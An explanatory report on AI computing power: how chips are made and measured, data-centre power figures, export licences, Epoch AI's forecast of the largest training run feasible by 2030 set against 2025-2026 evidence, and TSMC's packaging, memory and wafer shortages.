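# AI computing power: whether there are enough chips, who controls them, and where data centres should be built

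## How chips become computing power for AI

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic needed to make and run AI models. Ordinary processors can do this arithmetic, but far too slowly for a large model. Developers therefore use AI chips, which are processors built for these calculations, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Making a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. The chips are housed in data centres, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city.

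The debate about AI chips involves three main questions. Can manufacturers make enough chips for developers to keep training larger models? Who controls the supply, and how does that control affect safety and the balance of power between states? Should data centres be built in the United States, in allied democracies (those with a US security alliance, such as NATO members, Japan and South Korea), in the Gulf or in China? The answers are hard to judge without knowing how chips are made, how much computation they perform and how much electricity they use.

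### From a design to a data centre

The B300, a GPU that Nvidia sells for large data centres, starts as a circuit design. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD. Its engineers use specialised design software, and MacroPolo, an online guide to the semiconductor industry, lists Cadence and Synopsys as the main suppliers. Nvidia hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture the chip.

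The foundry in turn depends on lithography machines. According to the Dutch manufacturer ASML, these use light to print the tiny patterns that form a chip's circuits. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, calls ASML the world's leading manufacturer of such equipment, and MacroPolo lists it as the only supplier of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

The foundry uses these machines to print circuits layer by layer onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into dies. The die that does the calculating is called the logic die. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, estimates that TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry, does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Epoch AI also estimates that a logic die leaves this stage roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so a decision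 to make more chips takes months to increase deliveries.

A logic die is of little use on its own because it processes numbers faster than ordinary memory can supply them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is therefore placed beside it, in stacks of memory dies connected closely enough to keep the processor supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM production. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

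Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. TSMC therefore leads in both making logic dies and packaging them. Each chip needs a logic die, memory and packaging capacity, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Shortages of memory and packaging capacity have both delayed production in recent years.

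Nvidia describes much the same chain from the buyer's side in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). It buys wafers from TSMC and Samsung and memory from all three HBM makers, and it pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble and test the final products. The product sold is often a whole rack, a cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one machine.

The racks go to the company equipping the data centre, which may be a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, or an AI developer building for itself. Before the racks can run, the site needs electricity, which in many places means waiting in the grid connection queue, the list of projects seeking permission to connect to the network. The largest site Epoch AI knew of at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI and space company.

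The last link is the developer that uses the chips, which is often not the company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the terms for any one data centre are often secret. Customers rent chips by remote access, which means they use them over a network without receiving any hardware, and they may be in another country.

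### What the chips do, and how to count it

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inference is running a trained model to answer queries or do other work. Training happens in large, concentrated efforts, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

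The basic unit for measuring both training runs and chips is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. Because chips differ greatly in speed, the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. The H100 is an older GPU that is now commonly used for comparison. Epoch AI divides the peak speed of a chip, or of a whole data centre, by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is the H100's speed with eight-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure, but the higher speed depends on a shortcut called sparsity, which most work cannot use.

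The size of a run is the chips' combined speed multiplied by time. At full speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents working for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A real run on the same hardware does only a fraction of that much useful computation, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down.

### Why people describe data centres in megawatts

Companies seldom publish how many chips a building holds, but its electricity supply is much harder to hide. Epoch AI estimates capacity by counting fans and cooling units in satellite images, and checks the result against company statements and permits for backup generators. Power also tends to limit what a site can hold, so developers announce new campuses in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts).

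The power needed for a given number of chips can be estimated from the racks that hold them. Lenovo says its rack of 72 B300 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors consumes 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* data sheet gives 125 to 135 kilowatts for the previous generation. For planning, 140 kilowatts per rack is a reasonable round figure, which is 1.94 kilowatts per GPU. The GPU itself uses only 1.4 kilowatts of that, based on the figures in TechRadar's *Got a spare $50,000*. The rest powers the other processors, the memory, the switches that connect the GPUs, and other components.

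A cluster of 100,000 chips fills about 1,390 racks. At 140 kilowatts each they need 194 megawatts, or roughly 200 megawatts before cooling.

The whole site needs more power than the racks alone. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the example to about 220 megawatts of what it calls IT power. The site also needs power for cooling and lighting, and to cover losses in the power supply. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power use to its IT power use. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak demand of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so the site would need a supply of about 265 to 310 megawatts. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's cost model, it would cost a little over $8 billion, about two thirds of it for servers and networking.

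Anyone comparing two announcements has to check which of these figures each one uses, because the same 100,000 chips can honestly be described as a 200-megawatt or a 300-megawatt project. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so actual consumption is lower still.

A site's power in megawatts doesn't determine its amount of compute either. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites at the end of November 2026 show how much the ratio of compute to power can vary. The last column gives this ratio.

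| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon's site has more power than Oracle's but less compute, because its chips do less work per watt. The ratio of compute to power also changes at a single site as its owner installs newer hardware. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists a Nebraska data centre with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts two years later, which is about four and a half times the compute on two-thirds more power.

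All of these figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 200-megawatt site from a one-gigawatt site, but the last two rows in the table could easily be in the wrong order.

### Export licences

Governments can influence where chips go through export licences. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*, a guide for American exporters, defines a licence as a government document that authorises a specific export transaction, and says about 95 percent of exported items don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. It writes and enforces the rules and decides on licence applications.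 According to BIS, whether an item needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use, and exporters must determine this before shipping. For AI chips, the main technical characteristic is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The rules also cover some goods located outside the United States and their re-export from one foreign country to another, which gives BIS some authority over chips made in Taiwan.

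### How scarcity, control and location interact

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A seller can withhold a physical object from a buyer, but data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. Chips are also easy to count, large clusters of them are easy to detect, and a handful of companies dominate several steps of their production. Whoever controls the supply can therefore influence which AI systems are built, when, and by whom, an ability the paper calls allocation.

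A supplier's ability to choose its customers matters more when chips are scarce. If chips are plentiful, a buyer turned away by one supplier can go to another. But when several buyers compete for every chip, the order in which a supplier serves them helps decide who can train a frontier model this year and who has to wait, even if the supplier has no political aim.

A data centre's location brings in a second authority, because the centre operates under the law of the country it stands in. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a host government may have lawful powers to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. It also warns that model weights held abroad may be exposed to theft, and that a host state gains leverage once others depend on facilities that are slow and costly to replace. *AI Infrastructure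 Sovereignty* (2026) adds that compute is hard to move because it depends on the power, cooling and network connections at its site.

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies in which the location of data centres alone overstates how much control a country has, because ownership and supply chains also matter. When a data centre outside the United States uses American chips, the host country can send inspectors or cut off the electricity, and the US government can refuse to license the next shipment of chips.

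A developer that cannot get power at home has a reason to build in another country. Training is easier to move than inference because training has no users waiting for a response. During inference, Brookings observes, users notice the delay when a model answers from far away.

### Two meanings of "enough"

People who disagree about whether there are enough chips are often answering different questions. One is whether a single developer can get enough for one very large training run, which requires many chips at one site, or at a few sites with very fast links between them, and enough power to run them for months. The other is whether there are enough for everyone who wants them, including developers, companies that run models for customers, universities and governments. The number needed for everyone isn't fixed, because demand grows when prices fall or models become more useful.

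The world's total computing power can far exceed what is available for a single training run. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the largest single site ten months later, had about a tenth of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributed only about 15 percent of the chips delivered worldwide to 13 large American sites. Most of the world's compute was therefore in smaller or less visible facilities, doing other work and unavailable for one very large run. A developer with enough money and an early place in the queue for chips can train a record-breaking model during a general shortage, but may be unable to do so even when chips are plentiful if no site has the power to run them all at once.

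## Epoch AI's forecast of the largest training run possible by 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a forecast of how large a single training run could become by 2030. The largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and its researchers examined whether limits on electricity, chip production, training data or the unavoidable delays inside the computation would stop that growth before the end of the decade. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, whose training run was about 10,000 times larger than that of GPT-2 in 2019.

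The forecast is about what is technically possible. It doesn't predict that any company will pay for such a run, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if the largest run by 2030 were smaller. Epoch AI expected the hardware to cost around $200 billion. But the forecast does depend on assumptions about how fast the supply of chips and power will grow, and how much of that supply one developer can use at once. Those assumptions can now be checked against two years of evidence.

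### From chips to FLOP

The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with sixteen-bit numbers. Chips spend some of their time waiting, so Epoch AI assumed that they achieve 40 percent of peak speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

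A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest one known, would take about 145,000 H100 chips, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 58 million. Epoch AI estimated that one H100 uses 1,700 watts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, 58 million chips would need 98 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity generation in 2023.

Several changes should make the run much easier by 2030. Eight-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed of an H100, and a run can last six months instead of 100 days. Epoch AI also expected chips to become about eight times faster and four times more energy-efficient. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

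| Assumption | Chips needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, sixteen-bit numbers, 100 days | 58 million | 98 GW |
| Eight-bit numbers | 29 million | 49 GW |
| Six months | 16 million | 27 GW |
| Chips of 2030 | 2 million | 7 GW |

Epoch AI's own estimate was 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts of power, and assumed a slightly longer run than the one in the table.

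The gains from better chips are arriving roughly as expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s while its server draws only 1.4 times as much power per GPU. Developers have less room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. On the current trend, developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029. They also gain little from using more of each chip's peak performance, since Epoch AI found that the share achieved rose only 1.1-fold a year, in a sample of just 22 models. From about 2027, developers will need more chips, or faster ones, for almost all further growth in training compute.

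### Four ceilings

For each constraint, Epoch AI estimated how much would be available by 2030 and converted that into the largest run it would allow. The ranges are 80 percent intervals.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
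| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in the computation | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI based its estimate for linked sites on the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 gigawatts in 2024 and would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030 if it grew 15 percent a year. Ordinary computing would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied developer could put 26 percent of that, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run. The extra optical fibre to link the sites is cheap compared with the chips.

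Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, the pace at which manufacturers were expanding advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It didn't expect the manufacture of logic dies to limit production, since the 2 million H100s forecast for 2024 needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process. It then added up the chips made by 2030, allowed for faster designs, and again assumed that one run could use about a quarter of the total. Its central estimate was that a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

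Data was the most uncertain of the four constraints. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion of them. Under a common rule called Chinchilla scaling, a model should be trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or weight, so the indexed web could train a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, so the run would take 6 × 25 × 10¹² × 500 × 10¹², or 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

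This is less than half the headline figure, so the forecast depends on finding other data. Epoch AI counted images and video, with a central guess of 22 tokens for each image or second of video and a range of 2 to 290. It left out synthetic data, which is text that models generate to train other models. Synthetic data might raise the ceiling a great deal but would roughly double the compute required. Epoch AI also set aside sparse models, which could lower the ceiling. They use only some of their parameters for each token and could exhaust the available data with a tenth of the compute or less.

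The last limit comes from steps that a computer can't do in parallel. A model updates its weights after each batch of data, and every batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. At each layer the chips lose a little time exchanging results. The shortest possible run is therefore the delay per layer, times the number of layers, times the number of batches. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit. With 60 million tokens per batch and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, a nine-month run could still reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower connections between servers lower that figure, but it stays far above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

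Epoch AI therefore expected power to limit training runs first, and chips second. This order is not firm, because the power estimate follows the growth that utilities and analysts were already forecasting. A developer willing to build its own power stations three to five years ahead could get more power than this. Even with new gas plants included, Epoch AI expected power to cost only about 40 percent as much as the GPUs in 2030. If developers paid for enough extra power, chips would become the tighter limit, because chipmaking is harder to speed up. Fewer companies do it, and new factories need very specialised workers.

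### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 followed that July at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. The 2024 forecast had assumed growth of 4.1 times a year from Llama 3.1, which implies about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025. Grok 4 was about three times that size. From Grok 4, growth of 3.3 times a year would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030.

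Epoch AI's published growth rate is higher still. On its trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. But this mostly reflects the years before 2026. In May of that year, Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models had been limited since early 2025. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and no published estimate is close to that.

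A run of that size was physically possible. If all the chips at Colossus 2 were used to train one model for 100 days, at eight-bit precision and 40 percent of peak, the site could supply about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already the bottom of the range Epoch AI gave for a single campus in 2030. OpenAI's record gives some reason to doubt that any developer used a site in this way.

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, which would have put GPT-5 near 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models. Developers previously used most of their compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training, which teaches the model to reason through problems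 and respond usefully, took about a hundredth as much. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make larger amounts of post-training effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training by doing more post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the whole training budget, and further gains would then require larger runs again. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is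 no public figure for its training compute, so nobody outside the company can say whether Epoch AI was right.

GPT-5 also makes the remaining estimates harder to trust. When a developer publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI may infer its training compute from its benchmark scores. This works only while the relationship between compute and scores is fairly stable. If a new training method raises scores without a larger run, the estimate will be too high. A large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, which is blurring the definition of a run because it's unclear whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

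The largest runs also no longer produce the best models as reliably as they once did. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model. So a developer with enough chips for a record run can still see better uses for them. This weakens the case for treating 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as a prediction of what someone will build, though it doesn't contradict the forecast that such a run will be feasible.

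### How much compute one developer can put into one run

The assumed share of 26 percent affects both the chip ceiling and the power available across linked sites. Epoch AI based it on Google's stock of AI chips at the start of 2024, which was the largest of any company and probably about a third of the world total. It then assumed that a developer could use 80 percent of its compute for training, because running last year's model takes about as much compute as training it did. If this year's training run is four times larger, training uses four times as much compute as inference. Allowing for uncertainty in Google's stock, Epoch AI put the share between 16 and 40 percent.

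Later estimates of who uses the chips are considerably lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI first at the end of 2025, with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and Google DeepMind second with 1.58 million, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed. Between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide, depending on how long chips take to install, so OpenAI's share was 11 to 15 percent. Even if OpenAI had used all its chips, including those serving customers, for one training run, its share would have been below the assumed range.

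In practice, a developer couldn't put all its compute into one training run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. The other half had to cover experiments as well as final training runs, and in 2024 experiments took most of the company's compute. Cancelling every experiment would have freed 5 to 7 percent of the world's operational compute for one run, and a developer that kept experimenting would have had less than half of that. Grok 4 is consistent with this estimate. Colossus 1, xAI's main site in the first half of 2025, had 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of all those sold by the end of 2024.

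Google is the exception because it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and could still reach the assumed range by taking chips from its cloud customers and advertising systems. The 2024 calculation counted only Google's recent TPUs and set aside a fifth of them for inference, but subtracted nothing for cloud customers or advertising, which explains much of the difference.

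With a share of 6 percent instead of 26, the central chip ceiling falls from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the power available for one run across linked sites falls from 8 gigawatts to less than 2. The forecast still holds after this correction only if total supply turns out larger than Epoch AI assumed, and supply has grown quickly so far. The computing power of newly sold chips has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions implied growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, including gains from faster designs, so the actual rate is in the upper half of that range. Power is also growing faster than expected. OpenAI alone reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If it reaches 12 gigawatts and keeps half for research and training, it would have the 6 gigawatts Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP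 would need, although plans on this scale are often delayed.

The share of the world's chips that such a run would need depends heavily on how fast sales grow. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. At the current growth rate they would buy about 33 million in 2026. If annual sales then stayed flat, the world would have about 150 million by the end of 2029. A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need 16 million, or about 11 percent, and a developer with OpenAI's present share would have to use nearly all its chips. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would approach 870 million and the run would need only 2 percent. But those chips would draw about 370 gigawatts even at the efficiency expected for 2030, more than three quarters of what the United States generated on average in 2023. Power would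 therefore limit this growth long before 2030, which supports Epoch AI's original order of constraints.

Inference also makes a very large training run more expensive, because every chip assigned to the run could be earning money from customers instead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Epoch AI's estimate of demand at current prices is very uncertain, ranging from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Better hardware closes some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that capacity for agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute rose 2.6-fold. Still, if demand is growing at close to the estimated rate, the old assumption that 80 percent of a developer's compute could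 go to training looks too high.

The leading developers may make up for this by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates, as an illustration, that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent and these growth rates continued, they would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. A single developer could then reach the share assumed in 2024, but it would have almost no room to grow faster than the whole industry.

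From that point, fourfold annual growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. The 2024 forecast deliberately excluded investment decisions. When Epoch AI included them in May 2025, its central scenario still reached a $200 billion cluster in 2030, after the researchers had lowered their investment figures because the first version implied an unreasonable demand for power. In its conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits the largest cluster to $30 billion. At the same prices and run length, that would pay for about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, sixty times the compute used to train Grok 4 and less than a sixth of what Epoch AI considered possible.

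## TSMC and the chip shortage of 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 ranked electricity ahead of chips as the limit on the largest training runs. But when an analyst asked TSMC's managers in January 2026 whether power would hold AI back, they answered that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years earlier. They said the main bottleneck was TSMC's own supply of wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. TSMC isn't a neutral judge, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of its largest customer, Nvidia, also described his company's AI chips as heavily supply-constrained in June, as Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns* reports.

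The scarcest component has changed several times since 2024. It was first packaging and then high-bandwidth memory. By late 2026, packaging, memory and the most advanced wafers were all in short supply.

### Where the shortage lay

The most detailed evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the world's supply of each component went into the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The companies don't publish these figures, so Epoch AI calculated them in three steps. It first estimated how many chips of each type the companies made, mostly by dividing revenue by likely prices. It then assigned each chip to an earlier date, since chips use packaging capacity about eight weeks before they are sold, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. Finally, it multiplied the number of chips by the wafers, packaging and memory each one needs, allowing for those that fail,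 and divided the results by the total supply of each component.

Total supply is also an estimate. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process, or generation of manufacturing technology, by a likely price per wafer. (Processes have names such as 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each comes to about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated 385,000. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes a steady rise in between. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's figures for the total market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

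By this method, the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity and of HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers (here, those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes). A longer account of the method gives 87 percent for packaging, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic wafers. The packaging figures probably differ because one assumes a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers and the other about 645,000.

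Packaging capacity ran out first, with the four designers using 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then raised capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent. Epoch AI can't tell how much of the remainder was spare, how much other companies used, and how much reflects errors in its own estimates.

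High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth, partly because newer chips carry much more memory. A B300 has more than three times as much as an H100. US export restrictions also contributed by closing the Chinese market in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled memory just before the deadline, and Samsung alone sent them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. The restrictions left more HBM for American designers, but Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled in 2025 while the market doubled, and SK Hynix and Micron sold everything they could make.

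Packaging became a bottleneck again in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, according to the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Advanced wafers were also scarce by then.

### Why 12 percent and 86 percent can both be right

SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, up from just under 60 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Epoch AI's much lower figure of 12 percent is for 2025 and covers a different set of wafers.

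Epoch AI's count covers all production from 3 to 5 nanometres, which AI chips share with phones, computers and networking equipment. In 2025 most AI chips, including all of Nvidia's leading GPUs, used the older processes in that range. Apple alone probably bought more 3-nanometre wafers that year than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD combined. In 2026 all four AI chip designers are moving to 3 nanometres at about the same time, so their demand is shifting to a much smaller supply of wafers.

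Epoch AI's data indicates the size of the change. The world made about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which the four designers used roughly 380,000. At the rate of late 2025, TSMC would make 1.6 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, and AI's 86 percent share would be about 1.4 million. AI's use of wafers would therefore have to more than triple in two years, but would still equal only a little over a third of all the advanced wafers made in 2025. Most advanced wafers would still go to other products, even with AI chips taking nearly all of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers.

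Until recently, AI designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. Logic made up only $7 billion of the $52 billion that the four spent on components in 2025, so paying more for each wafer added little to the cost of an AI chip. Phone makers have also been giving up wafers, because expensive memory has pushed up the price of phones and weakened sales. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. Once AI uses 86 percent of 3-nanometre wafers, though, other customers have few left to give up, and further growth has to come from new plants. That casts doubt on the assumption in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that logic dies wouldn't limit production.

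### Why production is slow to expand

A new plant needs a cleanroom, a large hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. The tools can't be installed until the hall is ready, and then they have to be adjusted and tested together. At TSMC's second plant in Arizona, the building is complete and workers were installing tools in October 2026, but TSMC doesn't expect mass production until the third quarter of 2027. The company also started expanding late. SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC's annual investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

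Packaging equipment is itself scarce. Suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver it, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports delivery times of up to eight months, up from three to six. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned, and it has reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts on this year's orders.

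HBM also needs about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and the ratio could approach four to one with the next generation, HBM4. The vertical wires that connect the dies in a stack take up space on the silicon, and one faulty die can spoil the whole stack. Unless manufacturers build new cleanrooms, making more HBM therefore means making less memory for phones and computers.

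Packaging is getting harder because AI chips are getting bigger. Chipmakers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces packages of five reticles and is developing versions of nine and fourteen, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of its October 2026 call with analysts. A square package of five reticles is about 65 millimetres wide, so about a dozen fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At fourteen reticles, only a few would fit. TSMC can therefore package more wafers without producing more chips, although each chip may be more powerful.

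Failures at this stage are also expensive, because a bad package usually wastes the logic dies and memory already attached to it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, also reportedly need three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and Rubin could need seven times as much.

### Capacity, prices and the number of chips

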